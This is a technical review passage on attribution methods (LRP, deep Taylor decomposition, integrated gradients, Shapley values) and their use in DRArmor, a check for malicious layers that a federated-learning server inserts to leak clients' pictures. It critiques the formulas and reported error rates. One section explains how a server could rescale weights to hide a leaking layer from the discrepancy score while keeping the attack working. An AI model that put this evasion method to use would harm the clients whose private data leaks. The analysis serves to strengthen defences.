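Montavon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects buildings. A good reference point for a photograph would be the same photograph with the building blurred, because the two pictures would then differ only in the building. Finding such a picture for a deep network is slow and sometimes impossible. Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) instead treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below, applies a Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time, and works backwards to the input.

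Even a single neuron has many possible reference points. The neuron h₂ = x₂ − x₁ from the example equals 1 at the input (1, 2) and 0 wherever x₁ = x₂. The table shows how three rules divide its value.

| Rule | Reference point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule | (0, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| w² rule (nearest zero point) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z⁺ rule (positive contributions only) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

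Montavon and colleagues derived three rules that conserve relevance. The w² rule is for inputs that can take any value, and the z⁺ rule is for layers that receive only positive values, such as those after a ReLU step. The third rule is for pixels, whose values have fixed limits. Their fast version for deep networks uses the z⁺ rule in every layer except the first.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. If the client applies the z⁺ rule to the whole example network, h₂ gets nothing, because its contribution to the output was negative, and h₁ gets all 5. The inputs x₁ and x₂ then receive 1.67 and 3.33, instead of the 3 and 2 they received under the basic rule, so x₂ now ranks above x₁.

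The z⁺ rule also removes two of the differences between layers. It produces no negative relevance, so in a chain without positive biases, the absolute relevances add up to the same total in every layer. It ignores negative biases, so the ninefold jump at the imprint neuron disappears.

Nandi and colleagues write the DTD formula as Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂R/∂xᵢ, which is the Taylor formula with zero as the reference point and multiplies each input by its gradient. In the example, the output equals 3x₁ + x₂ near the chosen input, so the gradients are 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (3, 2), the same as the basic LRP rule. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) confirms that multiplying inputs by gradients always gives the same result as the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks, but it identifies DTD with a different rule, which keeps only positive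 contributions. As Nandi and colleagues introduce them, LRP and DTD are almost the same calculation, so if both gave a layer a low score, the second score would add little evidence.

### Objections to the theory

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that DTD does not justify the rules derived from it. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. Its gradient is constant as long as the same neurons stay active, but changes if enough of them switch on or off. The Taylor formula is therefore reliable only if the reference point lies on the same piece as the input, and the paper proves that applying the formula layer by layer does not make these pieces any larger.

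Sixt and Landgraf then checked where the reference points lie. They built a network with three layers, ten neurons per layer and random weights, and computed the reference points of four common rules for 1,000 inputs. Every rule produced some points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input, so those points lay on another linear piece. Some points even gave the same output as the input, so the difference between the point and the input could not explain the output. The network was untrained, but they needed only one counterexample.

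Staying on the right piece does not solve the problem either. If the reference point stays fixed while the input moves slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and reference, even though DTD was meant to be more stable than the gradient. If the reference point moves with the input, the formula gains an extra term, and a suitable choice of reference points can produce any relevance scores. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is under-constrained.

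The z⁺ rule also has a practical weakness. Each backward step multiplies the relevances by a table of non-negative numbers. After many such steps, the result approaches one fixed pattern, and the relevances of the later layers change only its strength. In an experiment with a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, 1,000 relevance maps hardly changed when the researchers asked for an explanation of a wrong answer instead of the right one. If a server altered only the late layers, the pattern of relevance in the early layers might therefore look the same as before. Tests that randomise a layer's weights can reveal this kind of insensitivity.

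These results do not show that every LRP score is wrong. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that maps change with the chosen class when researchers use the basic rule for fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule only for convolutional ones, although these maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

DTD's developers do not seem to have replied directly to the critique. In an earlier overview, Samek and colleagues defend the approximation on the grounds that the terms DTD treats as constant depend only weakly on any single neuron. Sixt and Landgraf accept that these terms can be constant locally, but object that nothing keeps the reference point within that region. This objection looks sound, so a client can show that a layer's score is correct only through experiments with known bad layers, not by relying on the theory.

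### Relevance in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models and many image classifiers, need additional LRP rules. They process tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. An attention step updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and it also computes the weights from the tokens. It therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the basic LRP rule does not determine how to divide relevance between them.

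*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares the two main solutions. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all relevance through the information they average. AttnLRP also sends some relevance through the weights. On the language model BERT and two collections of film reviews, CP-LRP more closely matched the effect of removing one token at a time, while AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete tokens step by step. Neither is clearly more accurate, so a client would have to decide which kind of removal matters.

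The same paper shows that the stabilised LRP rule can give different relevances to two networks that compute exactly the same function. In the earlier example, a neuron's inputs added up to 0.1. If the server multiplies that neuron's incoming weights by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, no prediction changes. But the sum is now 1, and with ε = 0.1 the neuron passes on 91% of its relevance instead of 50%. A malicious server could rescale weights this way to change a layer's score without affecting the model's accuracy.

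Software that lacks a rule for some part of the model can cause much larger errors. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) measured the relevance of position embeddings, which encode each token's position. They accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the total relevance in three sizes of the image classifier DeiT, and earlier methods had left this share out.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) examined image transformers that merge patches or limit attention to small windows. In five such models, existing rules did not cover every operation, and relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, so the usual tests did not reveal the error. The error would be serious for a client comparing layers, since a layer could have zero relevance only because the software had no suitable rule.

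HiLRP addresses this by sorting the operations in a transformer into four types, each with one rule that conserves relevance: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements. The scheme does not cover MobileViT, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach and runs LRP on the graph of operations that deep learning software already builds to compute gradients. It does not need a separate procedure for each type of model, so it could suit a client that receives an unfamiliar architecture.

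A faster implementation, in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass. Its result matches that of the stabilised rule except for a scale factor that differs between layers. This difference doesn't matter when comparing tokens, as in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses AttnLRP to score tokens. Anyone comparing layers would have to correct for the scale factors first.

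### Integrated gradients and conductance

Several other methods can score a layer or a neuron. Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, such as a black picture. It moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x.

Averaging the gradient over a range of inputs helps when the output no longer changes with the input. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the gradient times the input is also zero. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

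Layer conductance applies the same idea to hidden neurons. At each step between baseline and input, it multiplies the change in a neuron's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron, then adds up the results. This measures how much of the change in the output passed through the neuron. With 50 steps, it takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes per example, while LRP takes one of each.

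The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline. In a chain, this total is the same for every layer, even with biases, so the limitation of LRP applies even more strictly to conductance. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients within single transformer layers to measure how much each incoming token contributes to each outgoing one. It rescales the contributions to each outgoing token to add up to 1, so their total cannot distinguish layers either.

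### Shapley values and ablation

Ablation means removing a part of the network and measuring how much the output changes. In the example network, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, a change of 3. Setting x₂ to zero also lowers the output to 2, because h₂ becomes negative and ReLU sets it to zero. The two changes add up to 6 rather than 5, so ablation does not conserve the output.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a part over every possible order. For example, if the output is 0 with both inputs at zero, 2 with either input alone, and 5 with both, then each input adds 2 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so each scores 2.5. As Sixt and Landgraf note, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a particular set of four axioms, whereas DTD has no comparable justification.

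| Method | What it measures | x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | Share of the output score | 3, 2 | 6, −1 | One forward and one backward pass |
| DTD, z⁺ rule | Share of the output, positive contributions only | 1.67, 3.33 | 5, 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, conductance | Share of the change from a zero baseline | 3, 2 | 6, −1 | Often dozens of forward and backward passes |
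| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the part | 2.5, 2.5 | 6, −1 | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes for n parts |
| Ablation | Effect of removing only that part | 3, 3 | 6, −1 | One forward pass per part, plus one for the intact model |

For a model with 23 layers, exact Shapley values would require evaluating about 8.4 million combinations of layers. Sampling random orders reduces the computation but makes the scores less precise. Ablating each layer once takes 24 forward passes, including one for the intact model. Even ablation is too slow for scoring individual weights in a model with millions of them, so a common shortcut multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting it to zero.

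Removing parts can reveal influences that gradients miss. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a neuron that computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). When both inputs are 1, the sum is negative, so the neuron's value and gradients are zero. Gradient-based methods therefore give both inputs a score of zero, although removing x₂ would raise the value to 0.9. In the fully connected networks they tested, an average of 49% of neurons had such conflicts.

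Ablation can underrate duplicate neurons. If two neurons do the same job and either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear useless. An imprint layer consists of near-identical neurons, so removing them one at a time may reveal little about the layer as a whole.

Removing a whole layer requires choosing something to replace its output. In a chain of layers without biases, setting any layer's output to zero makes the final output zero, so every layer gets the same ablation score. Every layer also gets the same Shapley value, because the final output is zero unless all the layers are present.

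Bypassing the layer and connecting its neighbours directly is more informative. If an inserted module passes its input on almost unchanged, bypassing it should hardly affect the loss, while bypassing a useful layer usually makes the loss much worse. This directly tests whether the model needs the layer for its task, and the client can average the result over many examples. It works only if the layer's input and output have the same shape, so the client may have to bypass several layers together. Residual blocks meet this condition by design, but many harmless ones contribute so little that removing any one of them lowers accuracy only slightly.

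## Turning the scores into a list of suspect layers

Many harmless layers contribute little, so a low attribution score alone does not identify an inserted layer. DRArmor therefore combines a layer's relevance with its gradient, and in large models it also compares the relevance of neighbouring layers. The published description does not fully specify several steps, and simple calculations show that some of the formulas can point to the wrong layers.

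### The procedure

The client trains the received model on its own data as usual. Before sending the update, it runs the check once:

1. It computes the relevance of every layer, using a modified form of LRP for small and medium-sized models and DTD for large ones.
2. It divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its relevance. The result is the discrepancy score.
3. In the DTD version, it also measures how much the relevance values of each pair of consecutive layers differ, using the Wasserstein distance.
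4. It flags a layer if either result is above its threshold. The LRP version uses only the discrepancy score.

Nandi and colleagues argue for switching to DTD in large models because relevance can fade over many layers, and because LRP depends on its stabilising term and takes longer. In their simulation with 200 clients, DTD made a training iteration about 15 to 25% longer, while LRP brought an iteration on the ImageNet network close to 1.3 seconds. The check comes after local training, so a client that rejects the model has already trained it.

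### The discrepancy score

For layer l, the score is

D = ‖∇ₓf⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖R⁽ˡ⁾‖.

The numerator measures how strongly the layer's output f⁽ˡ⁾ responds to small changes in the input x, and the denominator measures the size of the layer's relevance. The double bars stand for a norm, which gives the size of a list of numbers as a single number. Nandi and colleagues suggest the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and expect an inserted layer to score high. A layer with gradient norm 2 and relevance norm 0.5 scores 4, while one with gradient norm 1 and relevance norm 4 scores 0.25.

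However, they justify the numerator with a different gradient from the one it uses. They expect the weight gradients that the client sends to the server to be unusually large in a layer built to leak, but the formula uses the gradient with respect to the input, which never leaves the client. The two can behave differently. Zhao and colleagues point out that when an attacker adds neurons to the FedAvg version of Robbing the Fed, the layer's weights grow but its weight gradients stay about the same size. Larger weights mean a larger input gradient, so only the input gradient would rise.

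The following calculations are derived from DRArmor's formulas. They are not findings that Nandi and colleagues report.

### The scaling factor shrinks relevance layer by layer

DRArmor changes the LRP rule by adding a scaling factor γ between 0 and 1:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · γ · Rⱼ.

According to Nandi and colleagues, γ should be higher for layers with high gradients that clearly matter to the output, and lower for less relevant or uncertain layers. Inserted layers should then lose relevance while ordinary layers keep theirs. This addresses a real problem, because under the basic rule every layer in a plain chain has the same total relevance. The totals differ once γ is applied, but the differences come from γ itself, and the paper gives no formula for it. The description also looks circular, because the client has to choose γ using the relevance scores that γ is needed to compute.

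The factor compounds as relevance passes back through the network. With γ = 0.9 at every step, a layer 25 steps from the output keeps 0.9²⁵ of the relevance, or about 7%, so its discrepancy score is about 14 times higher than without the factor. This depth is realistic, since the ImageNet network in the experiments has 26 layers, including three inserted ones. Any layer near the input would look more suspicious whether or not it leaks, which may partly explain why DRArmor finds inserted layers more easily at the front. Fading relevance is also one reason Nandi and colleagues preferred DTD for deep models, and the factor makes the fading worse.

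A single low γ has a similar effect. If a layer in the middle of the network gets a γ of 0.1, all the layers before it receive a tenth of the relevance they would otherwise receive. This raises their scores tenfold, even though the cause is in another layer.

The modified rule also drops the sign that the standard rule gives to the stabilising term. For a total of −0.09 and an ε of 0.1, this makes the denominator 0.01 instead of −0.19, so the neuron passes on −9 times its relevance instead of 0.47 times. The change matters wherever totals can be negative, such as at the output layer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also prints the rule without the sign.

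DRArmor's factor is also different from the γ in the established LRP-γ rule. That γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the total relevance stays the same (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*).

### Wide layers look suspicious

Suppose a layer's relevance adds up to 1 and all its neurons share it equally. With 100 neurons, each has 0.01, and the L2 norm is √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. With 10,000 neurons, each has 0.0001 and the norm is 0.01. Both layers have the same total relevance, but the wider one gets a discrepancy score ten times higher if their gradient norms are equal.

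Binder and colleagues find the same dependence on width for rules that conserve relevance. When relevance passes from a layer with R neurons to one with S, they obtain a factor of √R/√S. Going from 100 neurons to 10,000 gives a factor of 0.1, as in the example.

The gradient norm usually depends on width too, because a wider layer has more values that respond to the picture. If n values each respond with a gradient of size g, and the client adds up all the squares, the gradient norm is √n · g. The relevance norm is 1/√n, so the discrepancy score is n · g. The table applies this to LoKI, using a 32 by 32 colour picture, the 256 neurons that Zhao and colleagues suggest for a batch of 64, and an assumed gradient of size 1 for every value in an ordinary layer.

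| Layer | Values sharing the relevance | Gradient norm | Relevance norm | Discrepancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 neurons | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Ordinary, 10,000 neurons | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary convolutional, 64 channels | 65,536 | 256 | 0.0039 | 65,536 |
| LoKI's copying layer | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.018 | 3,072 |
| LoKI's first fully connected layer | 256 | 0.29 | 0.063 | 4.6 |

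The layer whose gradients reveal the pictures, shown in the last row, has the lowest score. Its neurons measure average brightness, so each responds only weakly to any change in the picture. The ordinary convolutional layer scores about 21 times higher than LoKI's copying layer only because it is wider. Dividing each score by the number of values in its layer would remove the effect of width, but the layer that reveals the pictures would still have the lowest score.

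Real networks do not spread relevance evenly, and the inserted layers do stand out in most of the plots Nandi and colleagues show. Their implementation or their networks must therefore differ from these assumptions in a way that affects the results. A user who follows only the printed formula may not get the same separation.

### Gradient size can cancel out

For the DTD version, Nandi and colleagues define relevance as

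R⁽ˡ⁾ ≈ ∇ₓf⁽ˡ⁾ · (x − x₀),

where x₀ is the reference point. The gradient now appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the discrepancy score. Take a gradient of (3, 4) and a step x − x₀ of (1, 0). The gradient norm is 5 and the relevance is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so D = 5/3. A gradient ten times larger, (30, 40), has a norm of 50 and a relevance of 30, and D is still 5/3. The score was meant to detect unusually large gradients, but in this form it cannot.

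D depends only on the direction of the gradient and the length of the step. Its lowest possible value is 1 divided by the step's length, which it reaches when the gradient points along the step. If the step is shorter than 2, every layer scores above 0.5, the only threshold value in the paper. If the client compares a picture whose 3,072 values are all 0.5 with a black picture, the step is about 27.7 long, and the lowest possible score is 0.036. The choice of reference point can therefore determine whether the check flags every layer.

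Nandi and colleagues say only that x₀ typically minimises f, whereas Montavon and colleagues looked for a point where the output is zero. DRArmor's version also takes a single step from the picture and adds up the products, while the full DTD goes layer by layer and gives each neuron its own relevance. The single step makes DRArmor's version fast, but results about DTD do not automatically apply to it. Nandi and colleagues also credit DTD with implicitly accounting for higher-order derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero within each linear piece, as Sixt and Landgraf note, so they add no accuracy there.

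Something similar happens with LRP, because in a ReLU network the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying inputs by gradients. A hidden neuron's relevance is therefore its value times the gradient of the output with respect to that value.

Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4), no bias and an input of (1, 0), so its value is 3 and its gradient norm is 5. If each unit of that value raises the output by 0.5, the relevance is 1.5 and D is 5/1.5, or 3.3. Making the weights ten times larger raises the gradient norm to 50 and the relevance to 15, so D is still 3.3. In this case the score depends on how strongly the neuron's value affects the output. That is closer to what DRArmor is meant to detect, but an attacker can easily change it.

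### How a server could lower the score

Rescaling weights can also change the discrepancy score D without changing any prediction. If the server divides that neuron's incoming weights by ten and multiplies its outgoing weight by ten, the gradient norm falls from 5 to 0.5 while the relevance stays at 1.5. D therefore falls from 3.3 to 0.33, below a threshold of 0.5.

The same change would not stop an imprint layer from leaking under FedSGD. If the server also divides the biases by ten, the same pictures activate the same neurons, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still recovers the picture. An attacker who knows that clients use the discrepancy score could therefore hide a layer from it without weakening the attack. Using the weight gradient in the numerator would reverse the effect, because the larger outgoing weights make that gradient ten times larger. This is another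 reason to settle which gradient the score should use.

Binder and colleagues' upper bound for a network's gradient grows with the size of its weights, but their bound for relevance under the LRP-β rule does not depend on the weights. A ratio between gradients and relevance can therefore change with the scale of the weights even when the predictions stay the same.

LoKI already includes an adjustment of this kind. Zhao and colleagues multiply the value in the copying kernels by a scaling factor and divide the next layer's weights by the same factor. A large factor reduces rounding errors and keeps later pictures from activating a neuron that has already captured one. It also raises the copying layer's input gradient without changing its relevance, which makes the layer easier for DRArmor to find. An attacker who chose a small factor to avoid detection would probably recover fewer pictures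 under FedAvg.

### Comparing neighbouring layers

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of values must move to match another. For two layers with the same number of neurons, the client can calculate it by sorting both lists of relevances and averaging the absolute differences. If one layer has relevances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the next has 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the distance is 0.2. Nandi and colleagues expect inserted layers to interrupt the usual transition from one layer to the next. The client can make this comparison without a trusted model.

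Layer width distorts this distance too. The distance is at least the difference between the two layers' average relevances, and each average depends on how many neurons share the total. The CIFAR-10 network in the experiments ends with a layer of 512 neurons followed by one of 10. If both totals are 1, the averages are about 0.002 and 0.1, so the distance is at least 0.098. For LoKI's fully connected layers, with 256 and 3,072 neurons, the minimum is 0.0036. If each layer shares its relevance evenly, the harmless last step of the network looks more unusual than the step inside the attack module, with a distance about 27 times as large.

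Each distance also belongs to a pair of layers, and the paper does not specify which of the two to flag. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 are inserted and have similar relevance values, so the jumps occur between layers 4 and 5 and between layers 7 and 8. Flagging the earlier layer of each pair gives 4 and 7, and flagging the later one gives 5 and 8. Either way, the client flags one harmless layer and misses two of the three inserted ones. With the simplified DTD formula, a layer may have only one relevance value, in which case the distance is the difference between two numbers.

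The paper introduces the discrepancy score in this version as "additional validation", which suggests it should confirm what the Wasserstein distance finds. But the rule flags a layer if either measure is too high. If each measure wrongly flags 10% of harmless layers and their errors are independent, the combined rule wrongly flags 19% of them. Requiring both measures to be too high would lower this to 1%, but also miss more inserted layers.

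### High or low relevance?

Nandi and colleagues are inconsistent about the relevance of inserted layers. They write that it is close to zero when describing the method, but when discussing the results for layers deeper in the model, they write that these layers have consistently higher relevance scores than the others. Both statements can't be true of the relevance in the denominator of the discrepancy score, because high relevance there would tend to give inserted layers low discrepancy scores, and the check would pass them.

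The second statement refers to a plot of gradients, so "relevance scores" may be a slip for gradient values or discrepancy scores. This reading would make the paper consistent, but the plots would then show only the high gradients that the hypothesis describes, not the low relevance.

The threshold is unclear for the same reason. The value 0.5 appears only in the captions of these plots, for both LRP and DTD, although the two methods produce scores on different scales. The formulas use separate thresholds for the discrepancy score and the Wasserstein distance, but Nandi and colleagues don't explain how to choose either. They may have rescaled the values before plotting them, since the printed formula can easily produce scores in the thousands, but they describe no such step.

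### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is easier to trust if its value has a meaning. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023) proposed D-SNR, which exceeds 1 when one example's gradient outweighs all the others in a batch. They weakened an existing attack step by step and found that it succeeded only while D-SNR was unusually high. Some untampered networks also scored high, for example when they had overfitted their training data. Garov and colleagues consider these alarms useful because such a network does expose an example. They interpret a high score as a sign of vulnerability, not necessarily of malice. In a similar experiment for DRArmor, one could weaken LoKI gradually and check whether the discrepancy score falls as the server recovers fewer pictures.

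When a threshold has no natural value, researchers can at least show how much their results depend on it. Carletti and colleagues published cautious, standard and strict settings for their checks. The limit for the largest loss, for example, is 25 in the cautious setting and 4 in the strict one. The team tested 30 settings from cautious to strict, and for one attack on ResNet-18 with ten clients, the area under the curve was 0.974.

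The stage of training also affects the scores. When Wang and Li trained an untampered ResNet-18, its highest Z-scores rose gradually over the first 18 rounds and then fluctuated more strongly. A threshold based on the first few rounds could therefore cause false alarms later. The discrepancy score may well drift in the same way, since gradients and relevances change as a model learns.

A user could run DRArmor on untampered models at several stages of training and record the usual scores for each type and width of layer. The user could then set the threshold for each type at the value that 99% of harmless layers stay below. If a model had 23 harmless layers and the errors were independent, each check would still have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm.

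This calibration requires untampered models with a similar architecture, which the client may not have. The client could instead calibrate on public networks, or look for layers that score far above the median score in the model it received. Using the median requires no reference models, but it only works if the client first corrects the scores for width and depth.

### Other decisions before implementation

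The user must also choose which form of the class's score LRP starts from, because every relevance is proportional to that value. The MNIST and CIFAR networks in the experiments end with a log-softmax layer, which outputs the logarithm of each class's probability. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 and 0.99 gives −0.01, so if the client starts from this output, the more confident prediction gets about 1/69 as much relevance and correspondingly higher discrepancy scores. Starting from the class scores before log-softmax avoids this, but those scores also change during training. Dividing all relevances by the starting value makes different pictures comparable.

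The client has many pictures but needs one score per layer. Computing the norm for each picture and then averaging the norms prevents positive and negative relevances from cancelling. Suppose a layer's relevances are (3, −1) for one picture and (−1, 3) for another. Each has a norm of 3.16, so the average norm is also 3.16. If the client averages the relevances first, it gets (1, 1), which has a norm of 1.41, and the discrepancy score more than doubles.

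Finally, the user has to decide what counts as a layer. Nandi and colleagues report eight harmless layers for their MNIST network, a count that matches its three convolutional, two fully connected, two dropout and one log-softmax layers. Dropout and log-softmax layers have no weights, so they have no weight gradients that could reveal a picture. Leaving them out would avoid some pointless alarms, but it would also change which layers count as neighbours in the Wasserstein step.

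## Error rates, and why precision falls on harder models

In their main experiment on DRArmor, presented in August 2025, Nandi and colleagues planted three LoKI layers in each model and counted how many planted and harmless layers the check flagged. It found most of the planted layers on every dataset, but in the larger networks it also flagged many harmless ones. In the worst case, a client would see about nine flags, only two of them correct.

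### The experiment

The simulation had 200 clients, twice as many as Zhao and colleagues used in their main test of LoKI. It used five image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet), and Cats v Dogs. Training lasted 15 to 200 rounds, depending on the dataset and the network.

Nandi and colleagues first put the three inserted layers at the front of each network, then repeated the test with the layers at random positions further in. They don't report results separately for each depth, so the experiment compares the front with a mixture of other positions.

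The table shows the average results per model. Nandi and colleagues did not report precision, but it follows from their other figures.

| Dataset | Harmless layers | Position of inserted layers | True positive rate | False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | Start | 98.0% | 1.1% | 0.09 | 97% |
| MNIST | 8 | Deeper | 90.6% | 5.9% | 0.47 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | Start | 91.3% | 7.6% | 1.75 | 61% |
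| CIFAR-10 | 23 | Deeper | 89.4% | 9.0% | 2.07 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23 | Start | 92.6% | 9.0% | 2.07 | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23 | Deeper | 88.9% | 7.3% | 1.68 | 61% |
| Cats v Dogs | 14 | Start | 84.2% | 14.1% | 1.97 | 56% |
| Cats v Dogs | 14 | Deeper | 80.0% | 18.6% | 2.60 | 48% |
| ImageNet | 23 | Start | 74.6% | 19.8% | 4.55 | 33% |
| ImageNet | 23 | Deeper | 68.9% or 74.6% | 31.6% | 7.27 | 22% or 24% |

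For CIFAR-10 with the inserted layers at the start, the check flags an average of 3 × 0.913 = 2.74 inserted layers and 23 × 0.076 = 1.75 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 2.74 / (2.74 + 1.75), or 61%. It is this low despite a false positive rate of only 7.6% because there are almost eight times as many harmless layers as inserted ones.

Part of the difference in precision between datasets comes from this ratio. If the CIFAR-10 network had 8 harmless layers, like the MNIST network, its precision would be 82% at the same error rates. More than half of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from the larger number of harmless layers. With 8 harmless layers, ImageNet's precision would still be only 59%, so most of its gap with MNIST comes from higher error rates.

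### Missed layers

Nandi and colleagues stress that DRArmor misses fewer than one inserted layer per model on average. On ImageNet, with the three inserted layers at the start of the model, the average is 0.76. If the misses are independent, DRArmor still misses at least one layer in 58% of models.

The consequences of missing a layer depend on which layer it is. In LoKI, the server reads the pictures from the gradients of the first fully connected layer. If the check misses that layer but flags the other two, and the client adds noise only to the flagged layers, the server can still recover the pictures, even though the true positive rate for that model is 67%.

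The published rates combine all three layers. An average of 74.6% could mean that the check always finds the layer that reveals the pictures and sometimes misses the others, or that it always finds the others and finds that layer only 24% of the time. Separate results for each layer would be valuable because the printed formula would give the layer that reveals the pictures an unusually low discrepancy score.

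### Inconsistent and missing figures

For the deeper ImageNet test, the published true positive rate is 0.746 and the false negative rate, the share of inserted layers that the check misses, is 0.311. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.057. The 0.746 may be a copying error, since it is also the rate for the front of the network. The published average of 0.93 missed layers also matches 0.311, which makes a true positive rate of 0.689 more likely. If so, the check finds 2.07 inserted layers per model and raises 7.27 false alarms.

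The abstract gives an overall true positive rate of 0.910, which is higher than the average over the five datasets at either position (0.881 at the start of the network and 0.847 deeper in). Nandi and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 0.910. They also report a detection accuracy of 87%, which matches the average of all the true positive and true negative rates in their two tables (0.870). The 87% figure is therefore better supported, but a client cannot tell from it how many flags to expect to be wrong.

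Nandi and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged. With three inserted layers per model, a true positive rate of 0.980 requires at least 17 checks, which would give 50 correct flags among 51 inserted layers. The checks could cover separate training runs or clients in the same run. Clients in one round receive almost the same model, so checking 200 of them provides much less information than checking 200 independently trained models.

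The paper gives no standard deviations for the detection rates either. In the tests by Carletti and colleagues, the highest false positive rate, 33.9%, had a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. If DRArmor's results vary as much, small differences between its rates mean little. On CIFAR-100, for example, the false positive rate fell from 9.0% to 7.3% when the inserted layers were deeper, while it rose on the other four datasets.

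### Depth and difficulty

Nandi and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to fading relevance and LRP's stabilising term, which were also their reasons for using DTD on large models. They also suggest that ImageNet's many classes require detailed features that dilute the relevance, and that deeper layers are more specialised, which would make an unusual layer harder to recognise.

They did not test these explanations separately. The next table orders the networks by their false positive rate when the inserted layers are at the start.

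| Dataset | False positive rate | Harmless layers | Classes | Residual blocks | Most channels in a convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.1% | 8 | 10 | No | 256 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6% | 23 | 10 | Yes | 256 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.0% | 23 | 100 | Yes | 256 |
| Cats v Dogs | 14.1% | 14 | 2 | Yes | 512 |
| ImageNet | 19.8% | 23 | 1,000 | Yes | 512 |

Depth alone cannot explain this order. The CIFAR and ImageNet networks have the same number of harmless layers, but the false positive rate on ImageNet is more than twice as high. The Cats v Dogs network has 14 harmless layers and does worse than both CIFAR networks. The layer counts are somewhat uncertain, because the Cats v Dogs network is a ResNet-18, which normally has 18 main layers with weights, but even 18 would be fewer than the 23 in the CIFAR and ImageNet networks.

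The number of classes doesn't explain it either. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the same architecture, and having ten times as many classes raised the false positive rate by only 1.4 percentage points. This comparison is also slightly uncertain, because Nandi and colleagues describe the shared network as having 10 outputs, too few for CIFAR-100. Cats v Dogs is clearer evidence because it has the fewest classes but the second-worst detection results. Its model also had the highest accuracy of the five without inserted layers, 98.1%, so a network can be hard to check even if its task is easy.

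Fading relevance does not fit the finding that DRArmor generally made more errors in deeper layers. LRP starts at the output and works backwards, so relevance passes through fewer steps to reach a deep layer than to reach the front. Any fading should therefore be strongest at the front.

### The stabilising term and skip connections

It is unclear whether the stabilising term contributed to the ImageNet errors, because Nandi and colleagues don't state which attribution method produced the error rates. In their plots, LRP separated the layers of the ImageNet network poorly and DTD did better. If the rates come from DTD, the term cannot have caused the errors, because their version of DTD has no stabilising term. If the rates come from LRP, the error rates of DTD, the recommended method, are unknown.

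*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* also confirms that LRP can be unstable when it divides by small numbers, even in a shallow network. The researchers trained a network with only three fully connected layers on digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It classified 91% of the validation pictures correctly, but the pixels that the basic LRP rule ranked highest did not match the digits well. The results for VGG16, a much deeper network, were also disappointing. The researchers judged the results by looking at pictures of the highlighted pixels and did not try to find bad layers, so their work does not show how many false alarms the instability would cause.

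Skip connections are another possible cause. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* reports that standard LRP often produced noisy explanations for ResNet-50 or failed to highlight the relevant parts of the image. The original method works for a skip connection that only copies its input, but it does not apply directly to one that changes the input's size.

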